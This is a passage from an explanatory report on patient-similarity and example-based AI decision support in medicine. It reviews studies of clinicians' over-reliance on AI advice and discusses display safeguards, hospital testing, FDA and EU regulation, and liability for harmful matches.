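People shown similar examples were more accurate than they or the AI had been alone. When the AI was wrong, they did about as well as they had without it, while highlighted features made them less accurate. People shown examples weren't simply copying the answers of the nearest ones, which would have given an accuracy of 63% on income and 60% on professions.

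The published counts suggest why the examples helped. The next table combines the two tasks and includes only cases where over-reliance was possible, meaning the AI was wrong and the person had been right when working alone.

| What the person saw | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 13 of 31 (42%) |
| Two examples, with the AI wrong about both | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Two examples, with the AI right about at least one | 11 of 23 (48%) |

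People resisted wrong advice far more often when the examples showed that the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases. Otherwise, the examples helped little more than highlighted features did. The counts are small, and one person could contribute several cases, but most participants who saw two mistakes said they became more confident in their own answer, which fits the idea that seeing the mistakes helped them resist.

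This warning was also reliable, at least in this sample. Whenever the AI was wrong about both examples, it was wrong about the case itself. In a medical version, a tool might predict that a patient will survive and show two similar patients who died after it had predicted they would survive. Software could check for this pattern so that a busy doctor doesn't have to notice it.

Seeing examples also led some people to reject good advice, because the AI was wrong about one of the two. When the AI was right and the person had been wrong, people ended up with the right answer in 26 of 42 cases with examples, compared with 25 of 35 with highlighted features.

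*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) found that showing people similar examples increased their reliance on an AI's wrong advice. The 274 participants, mostly psychology students and online workers, identified birds in 12 photographs with the help of a reference picture of each species. They answered, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right about seven of the 12, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the suggestion, and the others also saw highlighted areas of the photograph, the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data, or both.

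| Display | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 88.8% | 41.1% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted areas | 83.7% | 33.1% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 79.3% | 49.0% | 65.4% |
| Both | 72.7% | 50.4% | 63.4% |

People who saw similar photographs, with or without highlighting, were less likely to keep a right answer than people who saw only the suggestion (95% interval for the difference, 1.0 to 24.6 points). They also seemed more willing to accept correct advice, so their final accuracy was about the same.

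### Why the results differ

The studies differed in several ways that could explain this.

| | Chen and colleagues | Casolin and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Incomes and professions | Birds | Moles and melanomas |
| Examples | Two nearest | Two nearest | Three with the predicted label |
| True answers for the examples | Shown, with the AI's predictions | Not shown | Always matched the prediction |
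| AI wrong | 6 of 16 cases | 5 of 12 cases | 2 of 12 cases |
| Compared with | Highlighted features or no AI | AI suggestion alone | AI diagnosis alone |

The most important difference is probably that Casolin and colleagues left out the true answers, to avoid giving one group more information than the others. In 10 of their 12 cases, both similar photographs showed the species that the AI had suggested. Participants could compare these photographs with the reference pictures, so they usually saw two more birds that seemed to confirm the AI's answer, much like the label-matched photographs of skin.

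In a second part of the study, participants tried to guess the AI's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both examples matched its suggestion, the share of people who guessed that suggestion was about 34 points higher with examples than with highlighted areas. The examples helped them understand what the AI had concluded, but that is little help in judging whether the conclusion is right.

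The studies also conflict less than their main findings suggest, because they used different comparisons. Chen and colleagues found less over-reliance with examples than with highlighted features, but they had no group that saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. The prediction alone might have led to just as little over-reliance. Their participants also thought aloud, which may have made them more careful than people completing an online survey.

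Other experiments have had mixed results. Casolin and colleagues cite one by Humer and others in which examples helped people spot wrong advice, and another by Wang and Yin in which highlighted features helped people decide when to trust the AI but examples didn't. In a bird identification study by Morrison and others, which they also cite, convincing examples accompanying wrong advice misled experts more easily than novices. In Casolin and colleagues' own study, the effect of examples on reliance appeared only among people who were good at the task. Both results count against the idea that expertise reliably protects doctors from being misled.

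### Seeing the advice first

A list of similar patients is a kind of advice even if the software makes no explicit prediction. A doctor who sees that eight of ten similar patients died has received an estimate of the risk. It could therefore matter whether the doctor sees the list before or after forming an opinion.

Xu and colleagues tested this by showing some people the AI's diagnosis first, then hiding it and asking them to reconsider. Their final accuracy was almost the same as that of people who answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis. The gap was 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 among physicians, and neither difference was significant.

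The order seemed to have more effect on deference. Among lay people, the share who never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong was 8.4 percentage points higher, on average, if they saw the AI's diagnosis first, but this wasn't significant after adjusting for differences between the groups. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, with written explanations. According to the abstract, seeing the AI's answer first led to worse results in both groups when the AI was wrong. Final accuracy could still be similar because the AI was usually right.

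Lead author Orson Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, calls this a form of automation bias and says it affected even physicians. The study gives some support to designs that ask doctors for their own judgement first, but the evidence is weaker when doctors are shown similar photographs than when they are shown written explanations.

### What clinicians think of similar records

In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, about four-fifths of them nurses, on four ways to explain a prediction of whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital. Two methods highlighted words in the admission note, one gave written reasons, and one showed the notes of three similar patients, with matching medical terms in orange and others in blue.

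The clinicians judged each method from a single example. More of them reported greater trust after seeing similar patients or written reasons than after seeing highlighted words. Seven saw practical uses for similar patients, including treatment planning, which would be subject to confounding by indication. Fourteen wanted better explanations, such as more closely matched patients or highlights on more important words.

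Similar patients were nonetheless the least popular method for clinical use. Fifteen clinicians preferred written reasons and 12 preferred one of the highlighting methods. The paper gives similar patients an average rank of 4, the lowest possible, which would mean that everyone ranked them last, but the other figures imply that five people ranked them first. The paper's conclusion also reports a strong preference for similar patients and written reasons, although the rankings support this only for written reasons.

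As in the skin experiments, the software selected examples that agreed with the prediction. If it predicted death, it showed the three most similar patients who had died. If half of all patients like the index patient die, three similar patients chosen without regard to outcome would all have died only one time in eight, but this software would show three deaths whenever it predicted death. A clinician who trusted the prediction more after seeing those deaths would be responding to how the software chose the examples.

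The survey didn't test whether clinicians could catch a wrong prediction. The researchers had also removed examples with obviously incorrect or irrelevant information, which a hospital's software would not do.

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, studied 41 medical practitioners who often used clinical decision support. According to YangLu's *Clinical decision support*, participants confirmed or rejected prescriptions after seeing the patient's profile and an AI recommendation that was sometimes wrong. The recommendation came with no explanation or with one of four kinds: similar examples, the reasons for that recommendation, the AI's general rules, or what would have changed its answer.

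*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reports that practitioners dealing with chemotherapy prescriptions found examples, and explanations of what would have changed the recommendation, easier to understand than other kinds of explanation. They were also more inclined to accept recommendations that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations, which is worrying because chemotherapy is so toxic.

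An earlier study by the same team helps explain how this can happen. Rosenbacke reports that some practitioners skipped explanations because they seemed slow, repetitive or irrelevant, while others misunderstood them or read them only to confirm what they already thought. A list of ten similar patients is easy to misuse in the same way, because a doctor who favours a treatment can usually find someone on the list who did well on it.

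Rosenbacke reviewed ten studies of clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five, made no significant difference in three, and had mixed effects in two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. More trust is a poor measure of success, because it helps only when the advice is right. Casolin and colleagues cite a clinical study by Du and others that found no significant difference in acceptance of advice between examples and feature-based explanations.

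### Earlier work on searching images

Two older studies shaped much of this research. The first, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020), tested several forms of AI support on 302 people, most of them dermatologists or other doctors. Showing them the AI's probability for each possible diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Showing them similar images with known diagnoses brought no such improvement. When the researchers deliberately made the AI's probabilities misleading, accuracy fell even among experts, which casts doubt on the idea that physicians are generally resilient to misleading AI output.

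*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai et al., 2019) describes software that lets pathologists change what counts as similar. A pathologist examining prostate tissue could select the part of the image that mattered, use the best results to guide the next search, or ask for more or less of a feature such as fused glands. With these controls, pathologists found the results more useful and trusted the software more, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

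The pathologists also used the controls to investigate surprising results. If asking for more fused glands brought up the right kind of image, the software probably recognised the feature, and the pathologist might have missed something. A fixed list of neighbours doesn't allow this kind of test. The adjustable weights in the heart-surgery tool CHDmap might allow it, since a clinician could give more weight to the diagnosis and see whether the predicted outcome changes. However, the pathology study measured whether pathologists found the controls useful and trusted them, which doesn't establish that the controls help doctors catch wrong advice.

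### Record-based scores in real care

None of these experiments tested whether doctors treating real patients rely too much on similarity scores computed from records. The Stanford and Massachusetts pilots involved real care, but neither measured how often the information led a doctor to replace a good decision with a bad one.

The experiments also showed participants only two or three examples, without the summary of 50 patients or table of outcomes by treatment that a real tool might provide. Opening individual records might help a doctor notice confounding, but one memorable patient might also influence the doctor more than the averages do. Experiments in which people compare photographs of birds can't test either effect, so both need to be studied with doctors and patient records.

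Wrong advice is also harder to define. A photograph shows either a melanoma or a mole, but a prediction that a patient has a 30% risk of dying may have been good even if the patient survives. Researchers could use old records in which they know the neighbours are misleading, for example because none of them shares the patient's kidney disease. They could ask doctors for a decision before and after showing them the neighbours, and compare the effect of listing the nearest patients with that of listing patients chosen to agree with the prediction.

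Measuring over-reliance in real care would take a large study. Suppose a tool is wrong about one patient in ten, and doctors working alone would judge half of those patients correctly. Over-reliance is then possible for only one patient in 20. Suppose doctors who see only the tool's advice keep 90% of those correct judgements, and adding similar patients cuts this to 80%. To detect the difference reliably, a study would need about 200 of these patients in each group, and therefore about 4,000 patients per group in total. Laboratory experiments need far fewer people because their AI is wrong more often, but a doctor who has seen a tool be right nine times in ten may be less alert to its mistakes.

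## Safeguards, testing and regulation

A list of similar patients can make a wrong prediction look well supported, so the display also needs to show doctors reasons to doubt the match.

### What to show besides the score

The software should show the total number of matched patients and how many of them share each of the index patient's important conditions, such as lupus or poor kidney function.

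A distance is hard to interpret on its own, so the software could compare the index patient's distance from her closest match with other patients' distances from theirs. If 97% of people with heart failure have a closer match than she does, her doctor knows that the database contains few people like her.

The software should also show which items contributed most to the match. If the score uses one weight per item, the software can calculate exactly how much each item added to the distance between two patients. If the score uses an embedding, the software can list the differences between their records, but that list may not explain why the patients were matched.

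A summary of outcomes should include their spread as well as their average. An average improvement of 20 points could mean that everyone improved by about 20 points, or that half improved by 40 and half did not improve at all.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends telling doctors about missing, corrupted or unexpected data. A similarity tool should do this for both the index patient and the neighbours, and list any important items that the score never uses. FDA suggests putting the information that matters most for the decision first and keeping the rest available, to avoid overloading doctors.

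A tool can also show how reliable each neighbour's record is. *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) describes software for assessing stroke survivors' exercises. For each neighbour, the software shows the person's condition, how well the AI had assessed that person, and how much therapists had agreed on the correct assessment.

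When nobody in the database is similar enough to the current patient, the tool should give no prediction. Developers can set the distance limit using past patients whose outcomes they know. They would sort these patients by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, then compare predicted and actual death rates at each distance. If predictions are accurate for the 90% of patients with the shortest distances, but the tool predicts a 10% death rate for the rest when 18% died, developers should set the limit at the distance that separates the two groups.

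This limit can't detect differences in items that the score leaves out. Most of the patients it excludes will also have unusual combinations of diseases, and trials tend to provide the least evidence about them. When the system refuses to give a result, their doctors at least know to look elsewhere.

### Two displays for the same patient

Suppose the software finds 50 past patients similar to the woman with lupus, whose cardiologist is considering the heart drug. Both displays describe the same 50 people.

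| | Poor display | Good display |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 50 similar patients | 50 patients: 2 with lupus, 9 with kidneys as weak as hers |
| Closeness | Average similarity 0.91 | 97% of heart failure patients have a closer match |
| Reasons for the match | Not shown | Mostly age, heart function and current drugs |
| Deaths within a year | 16% | 8 of 50 (95% interval 8% to 29%), including 4 of the 9 with weak kidneys |
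| Deaths by treatment | 10% with the drug, 25% without | No comparison, because only 1 of the 9 with weak kidneys took the drug |
| Missing | Not shown | Severity of lupus, doctors' reasons for prescribing |

The poor display makes the drug appear to reduce deaths, even though every figure in it is correct. Three of the 30 patients who took the drug died, compared with five of the 20 who didn't. But four of those five had weak kidneys, and doctors had mostly avoided giving the drug to such patients. Among patients with healthier kidneys, 3 of 29 died with the drug and 1 of 12 without it, so the apparent benefit disappears.

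### Designs tested against over-reliance

In the skin experiments, the similar photographs could only match the AI's answer. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) instead showed examples of both possible answers to 16 orthopaedic doctors looking for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays. The software gave no diagnosis. Each doctor made a diagnosis, saw two similar X-rays with the same diagnosis and one with the opposite, and then gave a final answer.

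When doctors reconsidered X-rays after seeing examples, their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which was not a significant change. They changed only 16 of 288 decisions, 11 for the better and five for the worse. Going by the published percentages, the ten specialists corrected ten mistakes and made two new ones, while the six residents corrected one and made three. Yet the residents rated the examples as more useful than the specialists did. No comparison group reconsidered the X-rays without examples, so some corrections may simply have come from looking twice.

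The study can't show whether this design protects doctors from wrong advice, because the AI gave none. The neighbours could still mislead doctors. In one case, the fracture was hard to see, and the most similar X-rays came from people without fractures. In another, the X-ray showed no fracture, but its closest match did.

A tool for patient records could show the most similar patient who died and the most similar patient who survived. It would also need to show how many similar patients had each outcome. If 45 of 50 similar patients survived, showing only one example of each outcome would make death look as likely as survival.

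Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested retrieved images as a check on an AI's diagnosis. They asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to diagnose 12 chest X-rays each. The AI was right about two-thirds of the X-rays. For some, the software added four X-rays that other physicians had labelled with the disease the AI had named, for the physician to compare with the patient's.

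| What physicians saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The retrieved X-rays neither helped nor harmed physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong, but physicians working alone got only about a quarter of those cases right, so they had little accuracy to lose. The five-point gain when the AI was right is uncertain, because each figure for those cases has a margin of error of about 12 points.

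Lee and colleagues trained 16 therapists with examples before they worked with an AI. The therapists could explore a case's nearest neighbours and see where the AI had been right or wrong. They then assessed videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth, with an AI that was wrong about half the cases. Wrong output lowered their F1 score from 86 to 79 after this training, and from 79 to 68 without it.

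The training may have reduced the damage, but it didn't prevent it. The researchers tested whether each fall was significant, but not whether one was significantly smaller than the other. Therapists also accepted wrong output only slightly less often after the training (4.9% of decisions) than without it (5.6%).

### Testing before clinical use

A hospital should test the whole tool on its own patients, starting with old records. Developers should choose neighbours from earlier years and predict outcomes for later patients, leaving out each test patient's own previous visits. They should then compare predicted and actual outcomes for each group of patients, and count how often the tool finds close matches and how often it gives no prediction. Estimating a death rate of 10% to within three percentage points takes about 400 patients. A hospital with 60 lupus patients can't check its predictions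 for them with much precision, and should say so in its report.

The next step is silent running, in which the tool searches for matches for current patients but doesn't show the results to the doctors treating them. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, because a finished record includes results that arrived after the decision, while a live search may run before a patient's kidney result is back. Silent running also tests the predictions fairly, because the tool can't influence anyone's treatment. If the tool predicts deaths within a year, however, the hospital has to wait at least a year to check those predictions.

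Only a trial can show what happens when doctors see the results. It should track prescriptions and patients' health, like the trial of clinics proposed earlier, and also count how often doctors replace a good decision with a bad one. Researchers could ask doctors in both groups for their intended treatment, then show only one group the similar patients.

Randomising whole clinics makes the trial larger, because patients at the same clinic tend to be alike. The number of patients has to rise by a factor of

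$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per clinic and $\rho$ measures how alike they are. With 50 patients per clinic and a $\rho$ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98. The previous section's estimate of 4,000 patients per group would become nearly 8,000, from about 160 clinics. No published similarity tool seems to have completed all three steps.

### American rules

In the United States, the main legal question is whether a tool counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from that definition. FDA issued its current guidance on these exclusions on January 29, 2026. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it explains how the agency interprets the act. Software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

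1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies.
3. It supports health professionals with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let them review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

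The first condition rules out software that compares photographs of skin. It probably also rules out software that matches intensive-care patients by their heart-rate series, because the FDA counts hourly heart-rate readings as a pattern.

The second criterion could be a problem for any tool that searches past patients. The FDA interprets "other medical information" to mean independently verified studies, guidelines and similar material, and hospital records rarely meet that standard. A developer could reply that the act itself requires only that the information be medical.

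The third condition allows a ranked list of options but not an instruction to give a particular treatment. FDA also says it won't enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not the risk in the next 24 hours.

The fourth criterion excludes software for time-critical decisions, because doctors wouldn't have time to review the basis for its advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical", so it is unclear whether software for a decision made within a day, as with the girl with lupus, would meet this criterion.

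Separate rules apply to federally certified health record software. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the latest rule from the federal health IT office, describes certification as voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), since January 2025 developers of certified software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool and manage its risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of these facts, including who funded the tool, which uses are out of scope and what data developers used to train and test it. The requirement covers tools that learn relationships from training data, so it should apply to a learned similarity score but perhaps not to one with hand-set weights.

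A new rule, HTI-5, removes the requirement for these disclosures, which Pennic (2026) calls AI "model cards" in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, with some parts following on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional watchdog. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Once the rule takes effect, the FDA exemption may be the main federal reason for many developers to explain a tool to doctors.

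### Can a doctor independently review a learned score?

Suppose a tool uses embeddings to find the 50 patients most like the woman with lupus, then lists their treatments and outcomes. Four of FDA's examples are relevant, though none covers this kind of learned similarity score.

| Software | What the doctor can see | FDA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks cancer drugs using a database of studies | Full studies, and which ones best match the patient | Exempt |
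| Suggests follow-up for COPD from daily steps | Inputs, method, and a comparison with people of similar age and severity | Exempt |
| Ranks depression treatments using a database of studies | Inputs, but not the full studies or the best matches | Device |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases | Not the inputs, the key variables or enough about the training data | Device |

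A developer could argue for an exemption on the grounds that the patients are the basis for the advice and the doctor can see them. A doctor can judge whether medical papers are relevant without understanding how a search engine ranked them. Likewise, the cardiologist can open the 50 records and see that only nine patients have kidneys as weak as the current patient's. The FDA also accepts complex and proprietary software if the developer explains it adequately, and lists machine learning among the methods that a developer might describe.

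The opposing argument is that the choice of patients is also part of the basis. The cardiologist can't see which patients the software left out, and a different 50 might have had the opposite results. With an embedding, it may be impossible to name the variables that produced a match, which was one reason the mammogram software failed. By contrast, the COPD software compares patients on named characteristics, and the cancer software relies on published studies with documented methods. A hospital record may not include the doctor's reason for choosing the treatment. Reading 50 records at two minutes each would also take 100 minutes, and few doctors have that much time.

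The second argument is stronger when a tool lists patients with only a similarity score. The case for a tool like the Norwegian one is better, because it can show how much each of its 22 items added to the distance. It would still need to come with a description of its data, test results and missing information.

An embedding-based tool could help doctors check its list of similar patients by also offering a plain search by condition. If that search finds 40 people with heart failure, lupus and weak kidneys, but only two people on the tool's list have lupus, the cardiologist can see that the score gave lupus little weight. This comparison doesn't fully explain the score.

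Doctors could still miss a bad match from an exempt tool. For the exemption, the act requires that developers intend the software to enable independent review, but not that doctors actually carry it out. FDA says only that some developers may need to test this with users.

### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has no equivalent exemption for software that lets doctors review the basis for its recommendations. It puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, which normally requires an assessment by an independent body. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, so a tool that helps patients decide whether to have a back operation might be in class IIb. Some older software can stay on the market under transitional rules until the end of 2028.

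European guidance excludes "simple search", which means retrieving records that match stated criteria. A search for women over 50 with lupus could therefore fall outside the regulation, but software that ranks past patients to guide treatment would probably be covered.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment. Developers must use suitable data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. A learned score would probably count as AI, but a simple formula with hand-set weights might not. As passed in 2024, the act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2, 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties were not yet in force in early December 2026.

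### Who answers for a harmful match

Suppose the cardiologist prescribes the drug because similar patients did well on it, and it damages the woman's kidneys. The developer may have left kidney function out of the score. The hospital may have failed to notice that its laboratory had stopped sending kidney results to the tool. Or the cardiologist may have ignored a warning on the display that most of the matched patients had healthier kidneys than the woman's.

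In the United States, a malpractice case would usually ask whether the cardiologist acted as a competent doctor would have. Following software is not a defence in itself, and the FDA exemption assumes the doctor makes the decision. The hospital could also be liable if it chose or maintained the tool carelessly. Suing the developer may be harder, because courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under liability law.

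The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but must normally show that the software was defective and caused the harm. A court can presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

There don't seem to be any reported court decisions about a harmful patient match. Cabitza and colleagues warn that doctors may defer to a machine to avoid accusations of negligence, so the threat of liability could make over-reliance worse.

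Deciding who was at fault requires a record of what the doctor saw. Hospitals add patients to their databases every day, so repeating a search for similar patients a year later could produce a different list. The hospital should therefore save the software version, the original list, any warnings and the doctor's decision when the search is used.
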